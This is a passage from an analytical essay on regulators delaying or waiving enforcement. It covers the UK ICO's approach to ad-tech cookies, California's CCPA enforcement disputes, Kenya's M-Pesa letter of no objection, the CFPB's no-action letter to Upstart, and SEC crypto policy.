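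IAB UK welcomed the plan but wanted the ICO to coordinate it with the government. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 had just created new exceptions to the consent requirement, for purposes such as collecting statistics, and given ministers the power to add more.

The consumer organisation Which? was much less enthusiastic. In *The ICO's consultation on regulating online advertising*, it asked for "more effective enforcement, not less enforcement", and complained that the ICO had not clearly defined low risk. It also thought consistent enforcement was the best way to be fair to organisations that follow the rules.

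The ICO's *Our advice to government on potential changes to online advertising rules* (2026), published on 18 May, recommended changing regulation 6 itself. Under this proposal, publishers could store and read some information without consent for specified low-risk purposes. They could share limited data with other companies for verification, and could link sales to adverts across websites only if nobody could identify the people involved. Companies would still need consent to track and profile people over time and across services. The ICO stressed that the existing rules still applied, and any change would need Parliament's approval.

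This is a sounder way to relax a rule than promising not to enforce it, because Parliament can debate the wording and the regulator has conditions to enforce.

In its accompanying cost-benefit analysis, *Advice on a viable approach to creating online advertising exception(s)* (2026), the ICO expects a moderate net benefit. Publishers could earn more from visitors who refuse consent, and would have more reason to invest in privacy-friendly technology. The costs, such as updating systems, would fall mainly on publishers that chose to use the exception, which they would do only if they expected to profit. The ICO concedes that evidence for the gains is limited.

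The voluntary uptake is reassuring about costs to business but not about privacy, because visitors don't choose whether a publisher uses the exception. Their privacy depends on whether publishers respect the limits on sharing and whether anyone checks. The analysis also cites an IAB figure of £129 billion a year for online advertising's contribution to the economy, but this covers the whole market, including search adverts, so it is of little use in estimating the value of this change.

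### Entrenchment or a better rule?

The advice would still require consent for the practice that Killock and Veale complained about, in which an auction sends a person's browsing profile to hundreds of companies. Contextual advertising could give publishers a less intrusive way to earn money. If the government follows the advice closely, the new rule will probably be better than the present one, which treats harmless and intrusive cookies alike.

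The pause contributed little to the proposal, which came out of the government's growth agenda and a new statute. The ICO based it on workshops, citizens' juries and the call for views, all held long after 2020. The eight-month pause also cannot account for most of the delay in enforcement, because the ICO spent much longer negotiating before it and auditing after it.

Real-time bidding has become entrenched in a more limited sense. In 2019 the ICO worried that forceful action would hurt small publishers, and by 2026 it was citing publishers' lost revenue as a reason to relax the consent rule. The practice survived without a change in the law because companies could continue it while the ICO gathered information.

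That could also weaken the new exception. The ICO expects publishers whose visitors often refuse consent to gain the most, while those with almost universal consent may have little incentive to change. Some of these publishers may have earned their visitors' consent, but a website can also get it with a banner that makes refusal difficult. Unless the ICO acts against such banners, publishers that use them will have little reason to switch to the less intrusive advertising it wants to encourage.

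## California: the request not to enforce a privacy law before its regulations were final

In March 2020, a coalition of about 60 business groups and companies asked California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, not to enforce the state's new privacy law until January 2021, but he refused. The coalition cited the pandemic, as the ICO did seven weeks later when it paused its investigation, and complained that Becerra had not finished the regulations that would explain the law in detail.

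The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) gives people the right to find out what personal information a business holds about them, have it deleted and stop its sale. The law took effect on 1 January 2020, but *The Ad Industry Wants a Delay to CCPA* (JD Supra, 2020) explained that the legislature had barred Becerra from enforcing it until six months after he finalised the regulations or until 1 July 2020, whichever came first. The legislature had in effect put the risk of late regulations on businesses. If Becerra had finished by the start of the year, they would have had six months to study the regulations, but each week of delay after that left them less time, because the July date was fixed.

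### The requests

Five national advertising associations made the first request on 29 January 2020, when Becerra had published only one draft of the regulations. They wanted at least six months between the final version and the start of enforcement. This request had no fixed end date, so any delay in finishing the regulations would also have delayed enforcement.

On 17 March, 35 advertising groups asked again. Three days later the coalition sent a revised letter with many more signatures, according to IAPP's *Making sense of calls to delay CCPA enforcement amidst COVID-19* (2020). The letter, the California Chamber of Commerce's *Request for Temporary Forbearance from CCPA Enforcement* (2020), asked Becerra to wait until 2 January 2021. The other signatories included the Interactive Advertising Bureau, the technology lobby TechNet, UPS, and associations of grocers, toy makers and cemeteries.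 They said they supported the law's goals but offered nothing in return for the delay, such as a promise to honour deletion requests in the meantime.

The letter's first argument was that the pandemic had sent home the employees who were meant to build and test the new systems, so business leaders would have to choose between protecting their workers and avoiding a lawsuit. This was a real difficulty in March 2020, but it affected some firms far more than others. Susan Hintze, a privacy lawyer interviewed by IAPP, thought that the pandemic could not serve as "a blanket excuse" and that a company should have to show how it had prevented compliance. The request was also older than the emergency. CalChamber's *Amid COVID-19, Businesses Ask Attorney General for More Time to Comply* acknowledged that businesses had been asking for months for more time.

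CalChamber also cited an estimate, from an assessment prepared for the attorney general, that initial compliance with the CCPA would cost businesses about $55 billion. Most of that expense came from the law itself, so a six-month delay would have postponed it but not reduced it much.

The second argument, about the unfinished regulations, was better. The drafts contained duties that were not in the statute, and Becerra had issued another round of changes on 11 March, less than four months before enforcement was due to begin. A firm that built its systems around one draft might have to rebuild them for the next. One of Becerra's changes deleted a provision that had helped businesses work out when an internet address counts as personal information. Many businesses asked him to restore it, and his office replied that the issue needed further analysis.

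The signatories asked California's attorney general to suspend enforcement of the whole law, including duties that the statute stated clearly and had applied since January. A business did not need final regulations to know that it had to stop selling a customer's data when the customer objected. The coalition would have had a stronger case if it had asked for more time only on the duties the regulations added.

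### The refusal

An adviser to Becerra answered the March letter by saying that Becerra's office was "committed to enforcing the law starting July 1". The California Attorney General's *FSOR Appendix E*, which responds to public comments on the regulations, gives fuller reasons. It points out that businesses had been able to read the draft rules since October 2019, and that many of the rules merely restated the statute. It also treats the pandemic as a reason not to delay, because Californians were shopping, working and studying online more than before, so a delay would do more harm to their privacy.

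Some commenters had urged the office not to delay enforcement. They argued that firms losing revenue in the pandemic might be tempted to sell more personal data, and that enforcement would not be burdensome because the law let each business correct a violation before facing a penalty.

The office also refused a narrower request, for more time to build systems that recognise browser settings telling every website a person visits not to sell their data. The regulations would require businesses to respect these settings, and one commenter wanted the extra time because the wording of the requirement had changed. The office replied that the requirement itself had been in every draft. In both cases it added that it could use prosecutorial discretion, its freedom to choose whom to prosecute and when. Firms therefore had some reason to expect patience, but the office had not promised it.

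Becerra submitted the regulations for approval at the start of June. The state office that reviews regulations had received up to 60 extra days because of the pandemic, but Becerra asked it to hurry, as Akin Gump (2020) noted. In late June, the Association of National Advertisers urged the governor to scrap the 1 July start date, according to DRI's *Calif. Gov. Urged To Scrap July 1 Start*. Enforcement began on 1 July anyway. The regulations became final six weeks later, on 14 August, according to Bloomberg Law's *Becerra Issues Final Rules Under Landmark California Privacy Law* (2020).

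The text changed during those six weeks. Fox Rothschild's *What Changed In The Final-Final CCPA Regulations?* lists four provisions that Becerra withdrew at the last step, so firms that had prepared for them had probably wasted some effort. Waiting until January would not have given businesses a settled law, because voters approved a major expansion of the CCPA in November 2020 and further amendments to the regulations took effect in March 2021.

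### What early enforcement looked like

The attorney general's office began by sending notices to businesses it thought were breaking the law, including data brokers, marketing companies, media outlets and online retailers. According to Regulatory Oversight's *California Attorney General Sees Great Progress with CCPA Enforcement* (2021), each had 30 days to "cure", or fix, the alleged violation. A business that did not risked a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, or $7,500 if the violation was intentional.

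After a year, 75% of the businesses that had received a notice had fixed the problem within 30 days. The rest were still within their 30 days or under investigation (Mintz, 2021). By then the office had published about 30 examples without naming the companies. Most of the examples involved inadequate privacy notices, mishandled requests to stop selling data, or missing terms in supplier contracts, according to ZwillGen's *First Year of CCPA Enforcement is Dominated by the “Cure” Period* (2021). Hutnik and Schneider's *CCPA Update* (2021) found that in every example the company had corrected the violation and paid no penalty.

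The first large payment came in August 2022, when the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to a $1.2 million settlement. According to Ropes & Gray (2024), the attorney general alleged that Sephora had ignored customers' requests to opt out of the sale of their data, including requests sent through a browser signal called Global Privacy Control. The commenter had asked for more time on this requirement in 2020. It had been final for two years by the time of the settlement, and the law still gave businesses 30 days to correct a violation after a notice, so the state does not seem to have surprised Sephora with an unclear duty.

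The signatories' fear of unfair penalties therefore did not come true in the first year, at least in any case that became public. This was largely because of the cure period, which let a firm that had misread an ambiguous rule correct its mistake after receiving a letter, without paying a penalty. The cure period met most of the fair-notice objection without suspending the law for everyone, but it also let firms ignore the law until a letter arrived.

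There is less evidence on whether the refusal made businesses comply sooner. Firms that received notices in the summer of 2020 and fixed their practices within a month probably did so earlier than they would have if enforcement had started in January. Their speed also suggests that six more months were unnecessary for many of the problems the office found. But the office may have started with obvious violations that were easy to fix, and the 75% figure covers only businesses that received a notice. It doesn't show how the many other businesses behaved, or how much they spent on requirements that later changed. A survey of compliance before and after July 2020 would have been far more informative.

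### A late agency and a lawsuit

Proposition 24, which voters approved in November 2020, added rights such as the right to correct inaccurate information. It also created the California Privacy Protection Agency to write and enforce regulations alongside the attorney general. The agency had to adopt regulations on 15 subjects by 1 July 2022 and could begin enforcing the new provisions on 1 July 2023.

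The California Privacy Protection Agency held information sessions and invited preliminary comments, but did not formally propose any regulations until 8 July 2022, a week after they were supposed to be final, according to its *California's Office of Administrative Law Approves CCPA Regulations* (2023). It completed regulations on 12 of the 15 subjects on 29 March 2023, which left businesses three months to prepare instead of a year. The remaining three subjects were cybersecurity audits, risk assessments and automated decision-making.

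CalChamber sued the next day. It sought a court order requiring the agency to finish its regulations promptly and blocking enforcement of all of Proposition 24 until a year after the last regulation was complete. Under the second demand, a single unfinished regulation would have delayed enforcement of the other 14 and of the statute itself.

The trial judge gave the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) part of what it wanted on 30 June 2023, the day before enforcement was due to begin. In Sacramento County Superior Court's *California Chamber of Commerce v. California Privacy Protection Agency* (2023), he reasoned that voters had set two dates a year apart to give businesses time between final rules and enforcement, so the agency could not ignore one date and enforce the other. He also worried that the agency might finish the three remaining regulations and enforce them immediately.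 But he thought that blocking enforcement of every regulation until the last one was ready would defeat the voters' aim of protecting privacy. He therefore delayed enforcement of each regulation until 12 months after it became final, which moved the start for the first 12 subjects to 29 March 2024. CalChamber did not have to show that the agency's lateness had harmed any business.

The delay applied only to the new regulations. The agency could still enforce the statute, as Inside Privacy's *California Court Delays Enforcement of CPPA Regulations* (2023) pointed out, and the older regulations stayed in force.

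### Whether late rules earn a late start

The Court of Appeal unanimously reversed the decision on 9 February 2024. In *California Privacy Protection Agency v. Superior Court*, an opinion by Duarte (2024), the judges accepted that the agency had missed a mandatory deadline but rejected the idea that businesses should get a matching delay as the remedy.

A California court can order a public body to act, or not to act, only where the law clearly requires that body to do so. The agency had a clear duty to adopt regulations by July 2022, and anyone could have asked a court to enforce that duty once the date passed. CalChamber waited nine months, until most of the regulations were done, and did not explain why. The agency had no clear duty to wait a year before enforcing them, because Proposition 24 set a calendar date for enforcement and did not tie it to the completion of the regulations.

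CalChamber replied that the year's gap implied such a duty. Duarte conceded that the drafters might have included the gap so that businesses could prepare, but they might equally have wanted to give a new agency time to hire staff and set up procedures for investigating complaints. The official guide sent to voters did not explain the gap. If the drafters had wanted a year's delay no matter how late the regulations were, they could easily have said so. The legislature had written something similar in 2018, when it linked enforcement of the original CCPA to the publication of final regulations but set a latest date for enforcement to begin.

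The court also noted that the agency's own regulations gave businesses other protection. Before deciding to investigate, the agency may consider how long a requirement has been in effect and whether a business has tried in good faith to comply. This protection is weaker than a guaranteed year before enforcement. Proposition 24 had also ended the automatic 30-day cure period in the agency's proceedings and let the agency decide whether to offer one. It was therefore reasonable for the trial judge to worry that a rule could take effect one day and lead to a penalty the next, even if the statute did not support his solution.

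As policy, though, automatically delaying enforcement to match the agency's delay would make consumers bear the consequences of the agency's lateness and give firms that dislike a regulation a reason to prolong the drafting. A court order to finish the regulations puts the pressure on the agency instead. However, the ruling depends on the wording of one statute, and a legislature can give firms a fixed period between the final rules and enforcement.

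CalChamber lost on appeal, but the trial judge's order still blocked the new regulations for more than seven of the nine months he had granted. The agency never asked the appeal court to suspend the order while the case continued. It investigated companies during that time but, according to Ropes & Gray, had not imposed any fines when the appeal court ruled.

### A grace period inside the rule

The agency finalised its regulations on automated decision-making in September 2025, more than three years after the deadline. Businesses that use this technology to make significant decisions about people must comply from 1 January 2027 (California Privacy Protection Agency, *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy*, 2025). This gives them about 15 months to prepare with the final text, longer than the year CalChamber sought in court.

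This grace period was part of the rule from the start, whereas the European Union postponed duties under its AI Act by changing dates that were already law. Every business has the same date and can plan for it without guessing how long officials will wait to enforce the rule.

The agency's delay in writing regulations had already given businesses a much longer reprieve on automated decisions. The statute contained no detailed duties in that area, and the agency had told the trial court that it would not enforce the law there until it had finished the regulations. The delay therefore postponed businesses' duties, whereas on the other 12 subjects it left them with less time to prepare. Together with the grace period, it will have put off compliance on automated decisions until three and a half years after the July 2023 date that voters approved.

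## Kenya and the United States: two financial firms allowed to operate by letter

Safaricom in Kenya and Upstart in the United States each had a new financial service and were unsure how existing law would treat it, unlike California's business groups, which wanted more time to comply with a law that plainly applied to them. Each company asked a regulator for written reassurance and got a letter that let it operate in exchange for regular reports.

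### How M-Pesa works

M-Pesa lets people send money by mobile phone without a bank account. Safaricom, Kenya's largest phone operator, launched it in March 2007. A customer hands cash to a local agent, who moves the same amount of electronic money into the customer's M-Pesa account. The customer can then send it to another phone, and the recipient can exchange it for cash at a different agent. Agents pay for their stock of electronic money in advance, so neither they nor Safaricom extends credit to anyone.

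The Alliance for Financial Inclusion's *Enabling mobile money transfer* (2010), a case study written with Kenya's central bank, explains why mobile money was attractive. In 2006 only 19% of Kenyans had a bank account, and there were about 1.5 bank branches for every 100,000 people. City workers often supported families in the countryside. Most people who sent money within Kenya gave it to a relative or friend to carry, and others used bus companies. Nearly three times as many Kenyans had access to a mobile phone as had a bank account.

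Safaricom approached the Central Bank of Kenya in August 2006. The central bank had to decide whether M-Pesa was a bank under the Banking Act, which covered businesses that take deposits, run current accounts and lend or invest the money at their own risk. In January 2007 its lawyers concluded that M-Pesa was not. Customers' cash would sit in a pooled trust account at a commercial bank, where Safaricom could not spend or lend it and nobody would earn interest on it. Trustees would ensure the account always held exactly what customers were owed. According to Safaricom's *M-PESA Global Terms and Conditions* (2023), a trust deed signed in January 2007 still governs the money, with later amendments.

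The lawyers had a good point that depositors need protection from a bank mainly because it lends out their money and may not get it back, a danger M-Pesa removed. Their conclusion that M-Pesa held no deposits was more debatable, because a balance that a customer can withdraw at any time looks a lot like a deposit. The trust also could not protect customers if the bank holding the account failed.

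### The letter of no objection

The lawyers' conclusion left the central bank with little power over M-Pesa. The bank had a general mandate to promote sound payment systems, but nobody had tested whether this covered companies that were not banks. It had drafted a payments bill that would settle the question, but Parliament treated the bill as a low priority. The central bank therefore decided not to block the launch, and at first it told Safaricom only that the bill, once passed, would apply to M-Pesa.

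Safaricom wanted something firmer, since its part-owner Vodafone had invested heavily in the project. In February 2007 the acting governor agreed to sign a short letter of no objection. According to the Alliance for Financial Inclusion, its conditions included the following:

- Safaricom had to protect customers against fraud, loss of money, loss of privacy and poor service.
- It had to guard against money laundering.
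- It had to keep proper records and give them to regulators on request.
- It had to obey existing laws on its dealings with agents and customers.

The letter also required monthly reports, which let the central bank track how many people used M-Pesa and how much money they moved. The listed conditions do not include the trust account, although the legal opinion depended on it.

Most of these conditions were vague. "Appropriate measures" against fraud could mean almost anything, and the case study mentions no expiry date and no penalty for a breach. But the central bank gave up no power that it clearly had. By signing a letter that Safaricom wanted, it gained regular data and a reason for the company to keep consulting it. Safaricom sought the central bank's approval before each expansion, such as when employers began to pay salaries and schools to accept fees through M-Pesa.

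The central bank had also asked for a detailed plan for managing risks before it signed the letter. M-Pesa passed tests by Consult Hyperion, an IT consultancy, of its encryption, its backups and whether supervisors could trace every transaction. But Consult Hyperion had also developed the software. Its tests were probably useful to Safaricom's engineers, but a regulator should have wanted a second opinion from someone who had not built the system.

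### The audit of 2008–09

M-Pesa grew from 175,000 customers and 577 agents in June 2007 to 4 million customers and 4,230 agents by September 2008. It soon had more customers than all of Kenya's banks combined.

The banks complained that Safaricom was doing their work without a licence. The banks had to follow rules that did not apply to M-Pesa, and they could not use shopkeepers as agents to take in and pay out cash. Zain, the second-largest phone operator, accused the central bank of favouring Safaricom, because Zain's first money-transfer service had failed and it was still waiting for approval of a new one.

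In December 2008 the acting finance minister, John Michuki, publicly told the central bank to audit M-Pesa. "I don't know whether M-Pesa will end up well," he said. The central bank responded in January 2009 with a newspaper advertisement that defended its decision by citing the legal opinion, the trust account and its monitoring of the service.

The central bank was reviewing its own approval, so this was hardly an independent inquiry, but it did have some evidence from monthly returns and a customer survey. M-Pesa customers moved 167 billion shillings in 2008, less than 1% of the value that passed through the system for large bank transfers. A failure would have hurt millions of people but probably would not have brought down the country's payment system. In a September 2008 survey of more than 3,000 users, over 80% were happy with the service, although some complained that agents ran out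 of cash.

The same survey found that 21% of users stored money in M-Pesa, which was directly relevant to whether it was taking deposits. The central bank then looked at how long money stayed in accounts and found that only 1.6% of accounts had been inactive for more than 30 days. This suggested that few customers left savings untouched, but a customer who made a small payment every week could still keep a large balance.

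The audit improved supervision. The central bank added idle balances and complaint handling to its regular checks, which had covered neither before the launch. It also took steps to let banks use agents, which addressed part of the banks' complaint about unequal treatment without restricting M-Pesa.

### Seven years without full rules

In early 2010 the central bank expected to finish regulations on electronic payments that year. Parliament passed the National Payment System Act in 2011, and Kenya's National Treasury issued the detailed rules three years later in *The National Payment System Regulations, 2014* (2014). The regulations legally defined electronic money and the agents who handle it, and provided for a monthly limit on how much a person can load into an account.

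M-Pesa had become a national institution by then. It had 8.5 million customers in November 2009, and *Safaricom and M-PESA in Kenya* (Buku and Meredith, 2013) put enrolment at 15.2 million. *Enabling Mobile Money Policies in Kenya* (Di Castri, Gidvani and Muthiora, 2014) reported that Kenyans moved 192.6 billion shillings through all mobile-money services in March 2014. That was more than M-Pesa alone had carried in all of 2008.

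The letter may have made a payments law seem less urgent, because M-Pesa worked and the central bank was watching it. But the bill had stalled before Safaricom received the letter, and the dispute over M-Pesa gave the central bank a strong example of why Kenya needed the law. A refusal in 2007 might have left Kenya with neither M-Pesa nor a payments law.

The best evidence that Kenyans gained from the service comes from *The Long-Run Poverty and Gender Impacts of Mobile Money* (Suri and Jack, 2016), which estimates that access to M-Pesa lifted 194,000 households, about 2% of the country's total, out of poverty. The study surveyed households repeatedly between 2008 and 2014 and compared those that gained many M-Pesa agents nearby with those that gained few. The estimate would be too high if agents tended to open in places that were about to prosper anyway. The study also doesn't show that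 the gains depended on the letter as written, since a stricter letter or an earlier law might have allowed the same gains.

A stricter letter might have done more to protect competition. None of the listed conditions required Safaricom to let its customers exchange money with those of rival services. A payment service becomes more useful as more people join it, so an operator with a large lead can keep it even if a competitor charges less. By the end of 2009, M-Pesa was far ahead of Zain's new service. Safaricom's lead in phone subscribers would have helped it under any rules, but the central bank could have imposed a duty to connect with rivals much more easily in 2007, when M-Pesa had no customers to lose. The bank had concentrated on keeping customers' money safe and left the structure of the market for later.

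### Upstart's no-action letter

According to Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026), a Kenyan letter of no objection formally states that a planned activity does not violate existing law. The letter that the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, sent Upstart in September 2017 gave a weaker assurance. Agency staff said they had no present intention of recommending action against the company under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, but took no position on whether its product was lawful.

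Upstart runs an online platform that uses machine learning to decide who should get a personal loan and at what interest rate. Banks make most of the loans. Besides the usual information, such as income and credit score, its model considered an applicant's education and employment history. This could help someone with a good job but a short credit record, whom an ordinary lender might reject.

It could also create a legal problem. The Act bans lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. Under the regulation then in force, a lender could break the law unintentionally if a neutral-looking practice excluded far more people from one group and the lender had no adequate justification. Lawyers call this disparate impact. Black and white Americans attend particular universities in different proportions, so a model that rewards graduates of certain universities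 might disadvantage Black applicants even if it never uses race.

Upstart had applied for the letter, the first that the CFPB issued. In return, it agreed to follow a compliance plan and send the agency information about its loan applications, how it decided which to approve, how it reduced risks to consumers and whether it widened access to credit. The CFPB said at the time that the letter covered only the model described in Upstart's application and was not an endorsement of any particular variable or technique. The agency was collecting evidence on the use of unconventional data in lending and hoped to learn from what Upstart sent.

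This bargain was better than the one Clearview AI had proposed in Canada, because Upstart had to produce evidence on the question that made its product legally doubtful, and the CFPB could use that evidence to write guidance for everyone.

### What the 2019 results showed

The CFPB published some of the results in August 2019, in *An update on credit access and the Bureau’s first No-Action Letter*. According to Wiley Connect's *CFPB Highlights Innovative Uses of Data and Machine Learning in Credit*, Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model would have, and the average interest rate on approved loans was 16% lower. That reduction is relative, so a 20% rate, for example, would have fallen to about 17%.

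According to RegReport's *Bureau asserts use of 'alternative data' by one firm reaped benefits* (2019), the model was about twice as likely to approve applicants with credit scores of 620 to 660, just below what lenders consider good. Approvals rose by 32% for applicants under 25 and by 13% for people with incomes below $50,000. The CFPB also said the results for minority, female and older applicants showed "no disparities that require further fair lending analysis under the compliance plan".

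These numbers are encouraging, but Upstart had tested its own data. The traditional model was also hypothetical, as AFSA's *CFPB Releases Outcomes from Use of Alternative Data in Credit Underwriting* noted, so the size of the gains depended on that model's design. A model weaker than an ordinary bank's would have made Upstart look better. A higher approval rate also isn't necessarily good for borrowers, since some may take on loans they cannot repay.

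The statement about disparities had a more serious limit, because the fair-lending test compared Upstart's model with the traditional one. A new model can treat Black applicants better than an old one and still reject them much more often than white applicants. The comparison also cannot show whether a third model could predict repayment about as well with a smaller gap.

Kenya's central bank had an easier task because it could follow M-Pesa's transactions in monthly returns, and trustees could check whether the money in the bank matched what customers were owed. The result of testing a lending model for discrimination depends on which groups, models and standards of accuracy the analyst chooses to compare. A regulator that asks for data on discrimination therefore needs to settle the method before the firm starts to report.

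### The outside review

The CFPB renewed the letter on 30 November 2020. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter* (2022), the new letter had a term of 36 months. It was also stronger, because the agency itself now promised not to bring discrimination charges over the model. Sixteen days after the renewal, Upstart's shares began trading on the Nasdaq.

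Around the same time, several nonprofits objected to Upstart's use of educational data. Upstart agreed to appoint an outside monitor, the law firm Relman Colfax, to assess whether the model complied with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to the CFPB, the monitor found "statistically and practically significant" disparities in approvals for Black applicants. Relman Colfax eventually ended the arrangement because it and Upstart could not agree on how to assess compliance.

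The finding does not prove that Upstart broke the law, because a lender can defend a disparity by showing that its model meets a legitimate need that no less discriminatory method could meet. Relman Colfax and Upstart never resolved whether Upstart had that defense. But the review found a disparity that the CFPB's 2019 summary had given readers little reason to expect. Pressure from outside groups, rather than the terms of the letter, led to the review.

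In its 2025 account, the CFPB also criticized how the letter had helped Upstart's business. Other companies had similar models, but Upstart became a market leader after it received the letter, and outside observers seemed to treat the letter as official approval. In 2021 Upstart's partner banks made 1.3 million loans through the platform, worth $11.8 billion. The CFPB's leadership at the time of the account had already scrapped the policy behind the letter, so it had a reason to stress the failures. It also did not show how much of Upstart's growth came from the letter rather than from its technology or demand for loans. The claim that outsiders saw the letter as approval is more convincing, because investors and banks had good reason to prefer a lender that the federal regulator had promised not to pursue.

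### Why the letter ended

Under the 2020 letter, Upstart had to tell the CFPB about significant changes to its model before making them. On 13 April 2022, it gave notice that it wanted to add a large number of new variables. The CFPB replied that it needed time to study them. Upstart did not want to wait and asked the agency to end the letter. The CFPB did so on 8 June, almost a year and a half early. The termination order, quoted by Banking Dive, described the changes as "time-sensitive".

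The CFPB had not found that Upstart broke the law or the terms of the letter. But a month earlier, the agency had said it would put less emphasis on such letters because they had proved ineffective, so Upstart may have expected little more from the arrangement.

If a firm can give up its permission whenever it likes, it can also escape the conditions attached to it. The duty to wait for a review was the most valuable condition for the public, and Upstart dropped the letter as soon as that duty became a burden. Upstart then had to rely on ordinary law, like its competitors, but the CFPB could no longer see changes to the model in advance, just as the model was about to change considerably. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring a firm to keep reporting for a year or two after it leaves such a scheme.

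Machine-learning models also change far more often than a letter does, because lenders retrain them as new data comes in. The 2017 letter covered the model in Upstart's application. Requiring a lengthy review of every important change will drive the firm away, but without any reviews the letter soon protects a product that nobody at the agency has examined, and the CFPB never found a workable compromise.

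### What became of the rules

In June 2022, within a week of ending Upstart's letter, the CFPB published a guidance circular on how lenders must explain refusals based on complex algorithms. It later issued another on the same duty. But nearly five years of reports from Upstart did not lead to a rule on how to test a lending model for disparate impact.

In April 2026, however, the agency published a rule removing disparate impact from the regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, with effect from 21 July, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) described it as a rollback of fair-lending enforcement. The rule gives lenders a clear answer, since the CFPB will no longer use statistical gaps like those the monitor found. But it is a poor result when judged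 by whether it addresses the harm that first caused concern, because the regulation no longer covers unintended discrimination instead of setting out how lenders can avoid it.

The CFPB's January 2025 policy on no-action letters did not last either. The agency withdrew it on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, including both circulars on algorithms. The agency said in its Federal Register notice (2025) that it would keep only guidance that was necessary and reduced the burden on firms. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", but Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* still listed the policy as withdrawn in April 2026.

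In the same notice, the CFPB said it was cutting its enforcement back to what statutes required. Lenders now face less risk without a letter, so they have less reason to ask for one. In effect, this is much broader forbearance than Upstart received, and lenders do not have to report anything in return.

More relief may follow, because in May 2026 President Trump ordered the CFPB and five other financial regulators to identify rules and procedures that unnecessarily hold back financial technology firms. They had until 17 August to do so. PYMNTS's *Federal Regulators Reach Deadline to Identify FinTech Barriers* (2026) warned that the public might never see the results.

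### Do regulatory sandboxes work?

Many financial regulators now give this kind of permission through a standing programme called a regulatory sandbox. It lets selected firms test products on real customers under supervision, usually for a limited time and with some rules relaxed.

In the United States, the CFPB approved a product in December 2020 from Payactiv, a company that advances workers part of their pay before payday. It approved none of Payactiv's competitors. It later found evidence that Payactiv was telling customers that the agency endorsed the product. When the CFPB said in June 2022 that it was considering ending the approval, Payactiv asked the agency to end it. The CFPB also changed its general position on pay advances. It issued an advisory opinion on them in 2020, rescinded it in January 2025 as legally flawed, and four months later withdrew the document that had replaced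 it.

Britain has a much longer record. The most careful study of its sandbox, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), compares how much money firms raised before and after entry with how much similar firms outside the sandbox raised. This comparison was possible because firms entered in successive groups. After entering, firms raised more capital and were more likely to raise any at all.

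Regulators tend to choose promising firms, so comparing firms over time in this way is better than noting that sandbox firms do well. Even so, the regulator may have picked firms that were about to grow. If the effect is real, one likely explanation is that investors take admission as a sign that a firm is sound and its legal risks are manageable. Upstart's letter may have reassured investors in the same way. Other conditional permissions, such as temporary exemptions for tokenised shares, might also do so.

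Capital raised measures what firms gain from a sandbox, not whether their customers were better off or whether the regulator wrote better rules because of the tests. Investors might even pay more for a firm if they expect the sandbox to lead to lenient rules. To find out whether sandboxes improve regulation, researchers would need to study the rules instead of the firms. They would need to compare how long the rules took with the time taken for similar products that never entered a sandbox. They would also need to check whether officials changed a draft because of test results, and whether participating firms had to meet the same standard as everyone else afterwards.

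## Cryptocurrency firms and the US securities regulator

American cryptocurrency firms spent years asking the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for rules or a temporary exemption. Unlike Safaricom and Upstart, which each got a letter that let them operate under supervision, many of these firms were sued by the SEC. In 2025, under new leadership, the SEC dropped most of its cases about registration and began to write the rules.

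### When a token counts as a security

A crypto token is a transferable entry on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. Start-ups often sell tokens to pay for the software that is supposed to make the tokens useful. If such a sale is an "investment contract", federal law treats it as a sale of securities. The seller must then register it with the SEC and publish detailed information, or qualify for an exemption.

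The Supreme Court defined "investment contract" in *SEC v. W. J. Howey Co.* (1946). A Florida company sold strips of citrus grove, and a related company offered to tend the trees and sell the fruit for the buyers. The court held that the buyers had acquired securities as well as land, because they had put money into a common enterprise and expected profits from other people's work.

A start-up that sells tokens to fund its own project often fits this description. Resales on an exchange are harder to classify, because the second buyer has no contract with the start-up and may not know who is selling. A project may also stop depending on its founders. In 2018 a senior SEC official, William Hinman, suggested that a token might fall outside securities law once its network was "sufficiently decentralized", but the SEC never defined when a network reaches that point.

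If even one token on an exchange was a security, the exchange might also have to register as a securities exchange. Coinbase, the largest American crypto exchange, said the existing rules made this impossible. A registered exchange can admit only brokers as members, whereas crypto customers trade directly. It can list only securities that their issuers have registered, which few token issuers had done, and some tokens had no company behind them that could register them. The rules also did not explain how such an exchange could trade tokens alongside bitcoin, which the SEC did not consider a security.

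Some of these obstacles were gaps in the rules, but others were protections that the firms found inconvenient. Stock markets usually separate the exchange, the broker and the holder of customers' assets, which limits conflicts of interest. Crypto platforms commonly did all three jobs, so a rule that suited their existing business would have weakened that protection.

### A safe harbour and a petition

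In February 2020, Hester Peirce, an SEC commissioner, proposed a safe harbour that would have given developers three years to build a working network without registering their tokens. She thought start-ups faced a circular problem because a network cannot become decentralised until many people hold its tokens, but distributing the tokens may be illegal until the network is decentralised. Developers would have had to publish their source code, their plans and their own token holdings, and the laws against fraud would still have applied.

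Her revised version of April 2021 added progress reports every six months and an exit report. By the end of the three years, developers would have had to explain why the network no longer depended on them or commit to registering the tokens. The proposal was more careful than most of firms' own requests for forbearance, because it had an end date and set out what developers had to do by then. Its main weakness was that a failed project would probably have had no money to register its tokens, and customers would already have bought them. The SEC never voted on the proposal.

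Coinbase petitioned the SEC in July 2022 to write rules for digital assets, including rules on which of them are securities, and attached about 50 questions. It did not ask the SEC to hold off until the rules existed, but it kept its exchange running while it waited and offered no new limits on its business. In April 2023, with no answer, it asked a federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, to make the SEC respond. The SEC sued Coinbase that June for operating an unregistered exchange, broker and clearing agency, and rejected the petition in December.

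### Was existing law clear enough?

Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC from 2021 to January 2025, thought that most tokens were securities and that the *Howey* test was clear. He believed firms understood the law and simply disliked it. When the SEC rejected Coinbase's petition, it disagreed that existing law was unworkable for crypto. It also said that it had other priorities and could learn from its other work on crypto before deciding on new rules.

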